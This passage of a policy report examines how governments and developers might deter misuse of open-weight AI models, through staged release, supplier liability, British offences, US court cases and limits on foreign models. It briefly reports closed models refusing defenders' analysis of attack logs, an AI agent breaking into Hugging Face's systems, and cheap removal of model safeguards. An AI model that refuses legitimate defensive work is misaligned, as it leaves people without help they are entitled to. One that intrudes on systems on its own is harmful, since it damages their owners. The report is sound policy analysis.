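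Tests in 2026 show that open models are quickly getting better at hacking. According to NIST, the American standards agency, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for hacking as of June. TechInformed reports that British and American testers judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directed it and gave it initial access.

These tests measured what models could do to a simulated target, and none measured how quickly organisations repaired real ones, so they don't settle whether defenders or attackers gained more in 2026. The answer probably differs between organisations. A large software company can look for flaws with the best closed models months before an open model matches them. A small firm or a hospital may run old software for years after a repair is available, and in the model a slow repair rate cancels out fast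 discovery. Lone attackers can choose among targets, so the slowest defenders matter more to them than the average one.

Developers can give defenders a longer head start by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access through its own service, and it released the weights last. Tse and colleagues add that open release lowers overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. A staged release would deter an attacker only if defenders used the extra weeks to make repairs.

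### Protecting places and limiting the damage

Physical protection is an old way to stop attackers from succeeding. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime prevention programmes, describes airport screening as intended to detect and deter attackers. An AI model can explain how a checkpoint works, but the attacker still has to get through it. Attackers can also see physical protection, which may be why most lone offenders in the FBI's study chose poorly protected places.

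No country can guard every school, market and railway station. *Consequence Prevention* (Jackson, 2008), a RAND brief, recommends combining prevention with measures that reduce an attack's consequences, because officials can't be sure which threats will appear. Hospitals can prepare for mass casualties without knowing who the attacker will be, whether the weapon will be a bomb or a truck, or which AI model the attacker will consult.

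These preparations reduce *B*, the value of success. Suppose a hacker sees a 10% chance of extorting $200,000 from a hospital, and the attempt would cost $6,000. The expected gain is $20,000. If good backups mean that the hospital would pay only $50,000 to recover, the expected gain falls to $5,000, which is less than the attempt costs, even though the hospital's network is as easy to enter as before. These figures are invented and leave out punishment. The effect is much weaker on someone who wants attention, since an attack that kills two people instead of ten may still dominate the news.

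### Displacement

The most serious objection to denial is that attackers switch to something else. The standard evidence comes from the airport metal detectors that Dugan and Chenoweth mention. American airports installed them in 1973, and the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that the economist Walter Enders, working with Todd Sandler, also looked at other kinds of attack and found a one-for-one shift into complex operations such as kidnappings and hostage-taking, so the total number of terrorist incidents did not fall.

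In a 1993 study, Enders and Sandler evaluated six policies. Denying terrorists easy targets by fortifying embassies reduced the number of attacks in which they seized a building and held hostages, but assassinations increased in the long run. The threat of punishment, through tougher American laws against terrorism and the 1986 air raid on Libya, had no noticeable lasting effect.

A more cautious review for Public Safety Canada, a government department, concludes that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may displace attacks, and that fortifying embassies doesn't appear to reduce attacks on diplomats. It also finds no clear effect from punishing hijackers more harshly, though there was very little research on this.

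Trager and Zagorcheva argue that denial leaves attackers with targets they value less. If so, denial can be useful even when attackers switch to other targets. But the attack someone prefers isn't necessarily the one that does the most harm. For example, someone choosing between a bombing and a stabbing might prefer the stabbing, even though the bombing would probably hurt more people.

| Plan | Value to the attacker if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value to the attacker | Expected deaths |
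|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 100 | 20% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Stabbing | 30 | 60% | 18 | 1.2 |
| Bombing, after controls on chemicals | 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |

Before the controls, the attacker chooses the bombing. Afterwards the attacker chooses the stabbing, and expected deaths fall from 2.0 to 1.2. An official who counted only bombings would claim a fall to 0.5. If the substitute had been a vehicle attack with the same value to the attacker as the stabbing but three expected deaths, the controls would have increased expected deaths. These figures are invented, but they show why defenders need to consider the likely substitute before choosing what to protect.

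Morral and Jackson note in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (RAND, 2009) that successful deterrence can transfer risk to other targets, including some that the defender values highly. Nagaraj and Lee find a version of this in their model, where better detection shifts an attacker's effort towards irreversible harms if the attacker's total effort is fixed.

Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, expects violent groups to adapt when defences limit them, and counts the burden of adapting as one of the benefits of security. Terrorists in the 1970s and 1980s bore that burden when they had to learn new methods. A lone actor with less training and fewer contacts might have been unable to switch. A general-purpose AI model could reduce that difference, because the same program that explains one method can help its user learn another.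 Switching methods may therefore be easier for people with a capable open model than it was for the groups Enders and Sandler studied.

Switching between models is even easier. A user who finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro lacks some hacking skill can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and filtering a new model doesn't change the older, unfiltered ones already in circulation. Any developer can use this to excuse releasing its own model. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks, then released it after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing models. They object that this standard shifts with each release. Tse and colleagues likewise warn that small increases in risk can add up even when every release looks acceptable by itself.

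If only one developer filters out material, the main effect is that users who want the missing skill switch to another model. Filtering helps much more if the developers of all the leading open models filter out the same material, because then those users have no better model to switch to. Controls on chemicals, quick repairs and emergency preparations don't need that agreement, since they apply whichever model someone uses.

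## Can those who build, adapt, host or sell the models be held liable?

Developers of rival open models have little reason to agree on what to filter out, but governments could give them one by making them pay for harm their models help to cause. People who adapt or sell a model for a criminal purpose are the easiest to punish under the law, and Britain has created new offences to cover them. It is much harder to hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for what a stranger does with it, especially in the United States.

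### Why the law turns to suppliers

Police may never find a person who misuses a model at home, but the company that published the model is easy to find and has money and a reputation to lose. It may also be able to prevent the harm, as a chemical seller can by refusing an order. For similar reasons, governments threaten to punish terrorists' financiers.

In 1986 the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions under which it makes sense to enforce the law through a third party:

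1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter the offender directly.
2. The third party doesn't already have enough reason of its own to intervene.
3. The third party can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever the offender wants and whatever other suppliers offer.
4. Legal rules can lead the third party to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A pharmacist selling addictive drugs meets these conditions fairly well. Addiction makes the buyer less afraid of punishment, the pharmacist profits from each sale, few other shops stock the drug, and checking a prescription takes a minute. Open models meet the first condition but meet the third less well, because a user can often get the same file elsewhere.

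| Facilitator | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes the weights | filter training data, test the model, delay or cancel release | can't recall the model afterwards |
| Adapter who fine-tunes it for a harmful use | refrain from making or sharing the altered model | may be anonymous |
| Repository that stores models for download | remove a model, check who uploads | copies survive on other sites and home computers |
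| Hosted service that runs the model for customers | keep logs, screen requests, close accounts | customers can run smaller models at home |
| Payment firm | refuse to handle sales | many harmful models are free |

A hosted service is most like a pharmacist, since it handles every request and can refuse any of them. The developer has the most influence over what a model can do, but loses that influence when the model is released. Someone who adapts a model for a crime takes part in that crime, so legislators have started with adapters.

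### Britain's offence on image generators

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the clearest law aimed at people who supply AI tools for crime. Before the Act, British law banned making or possessing AI-generated abuse images, but not models specially trained to produce them. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders sell these models for significant profits, and one anonymous webpage had links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

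The offence covers two groups of acts:

- making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them
- possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition covers both a file of weights and a website that runs a model for its visitors. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register as a sex offender, which may frighten someone with a family and a job more than the prison term does.

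The ban on possessing such a model is the part of the British offence most relevant to private users. Police who find one on a laptop could charge its owner even if the owner had deleted every image. In the United States, by contrast, the Seventh Circuit's ruling in the Anderegg case protected the private possession of some generated images.

Someone who received the model without asking for it has a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who possessed or supplied it without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was also has a defence. The defendant has to prove either defence, and neither is available to a person who made or adapted the model. Police, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, have defences for their own work. According to the factsheet, another part of the Act lets ministers authorise organisations to test what models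 can produce.

The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models to make abuse images. The wording supports this for the developer of a general image generator, who didn't make it for that purpose. Some cases will be less clear, such as a model that someone fine-tuned on legal adult pornography but that may also produce illegal images. Prosecutors would need evidence of the model's purpose, such as the training pictures, the file's name or the seller's messages. That evidence is easiest to find when someone has advertised the model.

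Companies can commit the offence too, and a director or manager who consents to it or connives in it is also guilty. The Act extends the offence to acts abroad by British nationals and British companies, but not to acts abroad by a foreign seller with no British connection.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 did not take effect then. A copy of the official text from 25 August still marked the section as awaiting a start date. In November, the Ministry of Justice announced that four other sections had come into force (Powell, *MOJ circular*). That circular dealt with child abduction and pornography, so it is only weak evidence that section 72 was not yet in force. Until the section starts, prosecutors have to rely on the older offences concerning images.

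How far the offence will reduce supply depends on what adapters sell. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten sellers supply 1,000 buyers and the new law frightens five of them into stopping. If they all sell copies of the same file, the other five can serve every buyer at almost no extra cost, and supply hardly changes. If each seller makes models to order from a buyer's photographs of a particular child, the work takes time, and losing half the sellers would leave some buyers without a model. The offence is therefore likely to reduce custom work more than the supply of files already in circulation. Buyers can still learn to do the work themselves, but without the help of the few skilled creators most of them rely on.

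### Nudification tools

The same Act bans tools that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake intimate one. Ministers set out the ban in February 2026 in the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. This offence is already in force, and its test is easier for prosecutors to meet, according to section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

| | Child abuse image generators | Nudification tools |
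|---|---|---|
| Acts | making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | making, adapting, supplying, offering |
| Test | someone made or adapted the tool for abuse images | a reasonable person would think the defendant made, adapted or supplied it for fake intimate images |
| Main defence | did not know or have cause to suspect (not open to makers) | took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
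| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | not by late August 2026 | since 29 June 2026 |

Under the reasonable-person test, a seller can't avoid liability by claiming that an "undressing" app is meant for artists. The Home Office published its police guidance on the offence, titled *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on 15 October 2026.

The defence of reasonable steps is easier to establish for a hosted service than for someone who publishes weights. A hosted service can block photographs of strangers, check that the person pictured has agreed, and close accounts. Someone who publishes the weights can take steps only before release, such as removing nude pictures from the training data. A court might find that enough, or it might decide that a safeguard users can quickly remove is not a reasonable step. The publisher of a general model may not need the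 defence, because a reasonable person might not consider the model a nudification tool.

The two offences also treat private users differently. The section 99 offence applies to whoever supplied a nudification tool, not to a person who merely has one on a laptop. Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is, however, a separate crime.

### What hosts must do

Both British offences have exemptions for internet companies. A company that stores material for other people isn't liable if it didn't know what a file was when a user uploaded it, and promptly removes it or blocks access once it knows. A company that only carries the traffic is also exempt. European Union law has a similar rule for illegal content in general.

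Under this rule, one precise complaint can get a model taken down, because a host that ignores it risks prosecution. But the rule's protection also favours hosts that never look for misconduct. Kraakman's fourth condition is that the law leads the third party to detect misconduct, whereas a rule based on knowledge mostly leads it to respond when somebody else detects it.

British law requires more of platforms for images. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for failures. In November 2026 the government announced that pornography sites must compare uploads with a database of known abuse images, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). These duties do not cover models. A model repository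 could similarly compare uploads with a list of known illegal models, but an exact comparison would miss a copy that had been fine-tuned for a few more minutes.

Hosts that intend to facilitate child sexual abuse face a heavier penalty. Section 77 of the Act makes it an offence to run, maintain or moderate an internet service with that intention, with a maximum sentence of ten years. It would cover the administrator of a forum set up to trade abuse models, but not a large repository whose staff had missed one. In August, this section too was awaiting a start date.

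In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from federal prosecution. A repository can probably use this defense against a suit over a model that a user uploaded, but a developer that publishes its own weights can't easily argue that they are someone else's content.

Payment companies can sometimes act faster than legislators. Civitai, a site where people share altered image models, tightened its rules in the spring of 2025 under pressure from card companies. It lost card payments in May anyway, and days later it banned models made to depict real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe. The news site 404 Media then found that users had uploaded thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face. The card companies' pressure worked on Civitai because it wanted to sell subscriptions,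 but it didn't affect volunteers who uploaded copies.

### Three Supreme Court cases

Most harm from general-purpose models doesn't involve a tool built for misuse, so a victim seeking compensation from the developer has to argue that the company is responsible for one user's crime because it supplied a product useful to everyone. The US Supreme Court rejected arguments of this kind in 2023, 2025 and 2026, in cases that didn't concern AI.

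In January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the Islamic State group. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US law that lets victims of international terrorism claim damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to the act. They argued that the companies knew the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, and that recommendation algorithms had spread its posts. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the US Supreme Court unanimously found this insufficient, reasoning that failing to remove bad users doesn't amount to deliberately taking part in what they do. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and the relatives couldn't connect the services closely enough to the Istanbul attack.

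A publisher of weights looks even further from the crime than Twitter did. Twitter could have closed the group's accounts, while the publisher usually doesn't know who has the model and couldn't take it back. However, the opinion suggests that some goods may be so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding a foreseeable attack, and refers to a 1943 case about a drug company that sold a doctor far more morphine than a lawful practice could need. A developer that published a model after its own tests showed it could guide novices through making a biological weapon would be closer to the morphine case, except that the drug company knew which doctor it was supplying.

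Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, arguing that they had aided dealers whose illegal sales armed Mexican drug cartels. A 2005 law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, except when a company knowingly breaks laws on selling firearms. In June 2025, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* that Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the makers were accomplices. In a separate opinion supporting the ruling, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that Mexico hadn't identified the dealers who had broken the law (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). She concluded that Mexico was faulting an industry for "practices that legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit".

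The Court's reasoning would help an AI developer accused of being an accomplice, since knowing that some unidentified users will commit crimes isn't enough to make a company one. But Mexico had to prove that the gun makers were accomplices mainly because the 2005 law blocked simpler claims, such as negligence. No such law protects AI developers, so a victim can argue that the company was careless when it released the model, without showing that it meant to help anyone commit a crime.

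Gun makers' protection from lawsuits isn't complete either, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued Remington over how it marketed the rifle used in the shooting, and settled for $73 million in 2022. An AI company that advertised a model as willing to answer anything would invite a similar claim.

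In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies sued an internet provider because its customers shared music illegally. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 apparent violations, according to Stanford's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox issued warnings and suspended some customers, but the record companies considered this inadequate. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* reports that the lower court's ruling had exposed Cox to nearly $1 billion in damages.

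The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. A provider is liable for a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The record companies could show that intent only by proving that Cox had encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor argued separately that other forms of indirect liability should survive, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

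*Cox* decides only a question of copyright law, so it doesn't settle liability for injuries. If courts applied its test to injuries, the developer of a general model would almost always win, because the model has many lawful uses. Someone who removed a model's refusals and advertised it to fraudsters would be liable under both parts of the test. Hosts would gain the most, because the provider in *Cox* wasn't liable even after 160,000 notices, whereas under the British offences a host must act after one clear notice.

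### Lawsuits against the makers of closed models

Suits against closed providers argue instead that the company was in contact with the person and could have intervened. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content but hadn't told the police, and the attacker later opened another account. Victims' families sued OpenAI that year, arguing that it should have raised the alarm. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut in 2025, had already sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her.

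American courts don't usually hold one person responsible for another's crime, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The Tumbler Ridge families' claim is similar, though a company with hundreds of millions of users isn't in the same position as a therapist with one patient. Plaintiffs can also argue that a chatbot is a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a lawsuit over a teenage user's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

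These arguments mostly fail against the publisher of an open model. It had no account to close and no conversation to read, so it can't have ignored a warning. Evidence is also harder to get, because the conversation exists only on the user's machine, if the user kept it. The plaintiff can therefore challenge only the decision to publish, and would have to show that the company was careless in making it, months or years before anyone planned the attack.

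Companies therefore have an incentive not to know how their models are used. A provider that monitors its users learns things that may later make it liable, while a company that publishes the weights has less to answer for because it doesn't see what users do. Courts could partly correct this by asking what a careful developer would have tested before release, so that a company couldn't protect itself by choosing not to find out about the risks.

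### Helping terrorists

Criminal law on support for terrorism already covers some suppliers of AI tools. One American statute makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support", which includes training, expert advice and services, to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. The supplier has to know that the organisation is designated or engages in terrorism, but needn't want an attack to happen.

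In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld that law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, reading it to cover support provided to an organisation or in coordination with it, but not independent activity. Publishing a model for the whole world is hard to describe as support to one group, but fine-tuning a model at the group's request and sending it the file fits that description much more easily. Fishman's proposal to name such fine-tuning in the statute would mainly remove doubt about these cases.

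A second statute covers anyone who provides material support knowing or intending that it will be used in certain violent crimes, even if no organisation is involved. Prosecutors used it against Daniel Park, whom they accused of shipping chemicals to the Palm Springs bomber and who died in custody before trial. The statute could apply to someone who builds a bomb-making assistant for a lone attacker and knows the plan, but not to a developer who has never heard of the attacker.

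### European rules for open models

The European Union relies more on duties that apply before any harm occurs. Its AI Act excuses developers of genuinely free and open models from some paperwork. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against simulated attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

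People who adapt a model mostly escape the AI Act's duties on providers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they become responsible as the provider only if the modification used more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The AI Act therefore puts its heaviest duties on developers, while Britain's new offences mainly target people who adapt or sell models.

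Compensation comes under a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. If a third party's act also contributed to the damage, that doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a paid product on a model excluded this way can still be liable for that product.

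How much this matters for misuse will depend on whether an AI company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is acting commercially, and on whether a model is defective because it helped a criminal. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose has plainly failed its user, but one that gives a bomber correct instructions has done what its user wanted. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on fault-based claims in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

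### Would liability make developers more careful?

The main argument for liability is that the developer decides what goes into a model and when to release it. If others bear the harm from a bad decision, the developer will take too few precautions. In an invented example, an open model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Filtering the training data would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing expected damage by $5 million. A company that had to pay for all the damage would therefore filter.

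Many developers could not pay for all the damage from an attack. A company with $100 million in assets can lose only $100 million, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster than a $100 million one. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to prevent the larger disaster if insurers charged more for riskier models.

| Developer | Expected cost without filtering | Expected cost with filtering | Saving | Worth $2 million? |
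|---|---|---|---|---|
| can pay $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | yes |
| has $100 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | no |
| has $100 million and must insure for $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | yes |

Insurance works this way only if the insurer can check the filtering and estimate the risk. Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, but they have almost no claims from AI-assisted attacks. An insurer that guessed would charge careful and careless developers about the same, so the careless ones would have no reason to change. Some small developers would also be unable to afford the premium, and a university laboratory might stop publishing models.

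Proving causation is another obstacle. If a model raises the success rate of a certain kind of attack from 10% to 15%, ten of every 15 successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one of them is a third. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused the harm. Without better evidence about the individual case, every victim would lose, even though the model caused a third of the successes. Victims would start winning only if the model more than doubled the success rate. A court could instead make the developer pay a third of each victim's damages. American courts have divided damages in a similar way among makers of a harmful drug when nobody could tell which company's pills a patient had taken, but that remains unusual.

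Liability may also deter developers too strongly, because a company that publishes a free model receives little of the benefit. If the model is worth $300 million to its users, brings its developer $4 million and carries an expected liability of $5 million, the developer won't publish it, even though the public would gain far more than it would lose. But if the model had a 0.5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $500 million, and keeping it private would be better. People often disagree about developer liability because they disagree about the expected damage.

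In 2024, California's legislature passed a version of the idea, SB 1047. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the most expensive models, including open ones, over catastrophic harm if they had neglected safety duties. Opponents said it would discourage companies from publishing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of how they were used.

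A legislature can limit the harm to openness by shielding developers from liability if they follow set precautions, such as filtering out the most dangerous material, having outsiders test the model and releasing it in stages. That gives a company the assurance Schelling thought every threat needs, that it won't be punished if it complies. But the list is hard to keep current. Precautions that were sensible for one year's models may be inadequate for the next year's, and a company that followed an outdated list would still be protected.

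Negligence suits and safe harbours do little about anonymous uploaders. A person who strips out a model's safeguards and posts the result under a false name has no reputation to lose and probably too little money to be worth suing. That leaves the repository as the only party the law can reach, and it could ask people who upload altered versions of the most capable models to prove who they are. Most uploaders are harmless hobbyists who would find this a nuisance, and determined uploaders could share files directly with one another. Even so, a novice who has to search private channels for a model is more likely to give up, or to meet an undercover police officer, than one who can find it on a popular site.

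Strict rules in one country may also lead users to models from developers abroad. When courts can reach a developer, liability works best by influencing its future decisions. A judgment can make the company, its insurers and its competitors more careful about later releases, but it can't remove a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

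## What can a government do about models released in another country?

Domestic courts have little power over a foreign developer, and the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was almost three months ahead of the best American open model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American AI company's finding that the newest open model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is a closed American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The company that reported the finding competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The committee adds that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove the Chinese model's safeguards.

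In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korean lawmakers had no power over the developer of either the tool or the model.

A government can test foreign models before their release, limit their purchase or hosting at home, control exports to the companies that make them, or put pressure on the other country's government.

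### Review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary review of new AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government also choose which partners get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

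The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit. According to PBS, Trump had declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The test covers only hacking, so giving excellent advice on biological weapons would not qualify a model for review.

PBS describes the arrangement as a collaboration with US companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The text doesn't exclude foreign developers, but a Chinese company has little reason to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

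Testers can sometimes evaluate a model without the developer's cooperation. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, which gave British and American institutes time to publish a preliminary evaluation. An agreement to keep such a gap, and to lengthen it for the most capable models, would require less of China than sharing unreleased models. But if the testers had found a serious danger, they could only have warned people, because only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have delayed the release of the weights.

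Other parts of the order help no matter which country a model comes from. Officials must set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though police still have to find them.

### What withholding one model achieves

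Suppose an American developer keeps a dangerous model private while foreign companies continue to publish theirs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out who this delays. The paper compares four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, open release with safeguards, and open release with almost no safeguards.

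The people affected fall into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its abilities or buy access through a middleman. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer software maintainers who can't easily do any of those things. Opportunistic attackers, who probably include most lone misusers, use whatever is easy to get.

Commey assumes that:

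- the developer already has the model and keeps to its announced plan
- the wait for an adequate substitute is random, with a constant chance of finding one at any moment, and independent for each group
- a group either has the capability or lacks it, with nothing in between
- in the basic version, open release gives everyone the capability at once, and sophisticated adversaries can remove its safeguards.

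If a group finds substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Releasing the model openly raises the group's chance of having the capability at that date by the same amount. Withholding the model therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

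Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The table applies these rates to one year of withholding.

| Group | Has a substitute after a year | Added by open release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | about 100 points |

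Open release helps defenders catch up with sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. If the same gain in access did as much good for defenders as it did harm in the hands of either group of attackers, release would add 0.50 units of protection and 1.39 units of harm. Defenders would have to be about 2.8 times as effective as attackers for protection to equal harm. This comparison leaves out the other benefits of open models and the disadvantage of being unable to recall them, both of which Commey includes in the full calculation.

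Foreign releases change the last row. If open models from abroad match the withheld model after three months on average (a rate of 4 a year), the chance that opportunistic attackers still lack the capability is 72% after one month, 37% after three months and 2% after a year. Withholding the model would then delay them by a few months. Commey's assumption that groups find substitutes independently is also a poor fit here, because a foreign open release becomes available to everyone on the same day.

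Defenders benefit from those months only if they use them. In one of Commey's cases, defenders get a year's head start but need two years on average to put protection in place, while adversaries need three months to find a substitute. The defenders finish first only 11% of the time, and a longer head start would barely help.

Commey also compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, and hosted access only came out best in 18.3%. The share for hosted access was 38.2% in the highest quarter of the range for harm from opportunistic misuse and 2.5% in the lowest. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and nobody has measured how fast any of the groups finds substitutes.

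### Barring foreign models at home

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Its 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs also want a standard record of the AI components in a product and an American programme to build open-weight models.

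They are mainly worried about dependence on China. The report compares the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which a House committee warned about in 2012 and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. Senator Tom Cotton, who also wants to ban contractors from using Chinese models, worries that the models could contain backdoors, Semafor reports. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that a July order, which became public in October, already requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with them.

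These rules influence organisations that have something to lose by breaking them, such as contractors, which sign agreements, submit to audits and can lose their government business. A fraudster with a downloaded model has no contract to lose, and the DeepSeek order doesn't cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). Even contractors will be hard to check, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, as the House Homeland Security Committee warns.

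A ban on private possession would have the same lopsided effect. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a Chinese model and 100 of them use it for crime. If the ban persuades 80% of the lawful users to delete it but only 10% of the criminals, 79,920 honest people lose the tool and 90 criminals keep it. (These figures are invented.)

Some lawful users of foreign open models are defending against cyberattacks. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines. Commey notes that this doesn't show how often such refusals happen. A company barred from using Chinese models would have needed another open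 model or a provider willing to make an exception.

Limits on hosting could affect private users more, because few can run the largest models themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Some American companies already host Chinese models, and Airbnb says it uses Chinese open models only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Closing down such hosting would push some users to hosts abroad, though, and lose the records that American hosts can keep. Requiring hosts to screen requests to any highly capable model, wherever its developer is based, would keep those records available as evidence.

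Replacing Chinese models with American ones would reduce dependence on China, but people could use a downloaded American model just as privately. The switch would help deterrence because American courts and testers can reach the developer before its next release.

### Export controls and pressure

American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained. The US Commerce Department has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named foreign organisations. Z.ai still produced the model that NIST identified as the most capable open model for hacking at the time. The United States has also relaxed some controls. Since January 2026 it has considered sales of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 to approved buyers in China case by case. Previously, its default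 was to refuse these sales.

Pressuring the Chinese government avoids the main problem with deterring a home user, because the government is easy to find and has a great deal to lose. But it also wants Chinese models to spread. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds help developers bear their losses. An American threat would have to outweigh the benefits the government expects from the models' spread.

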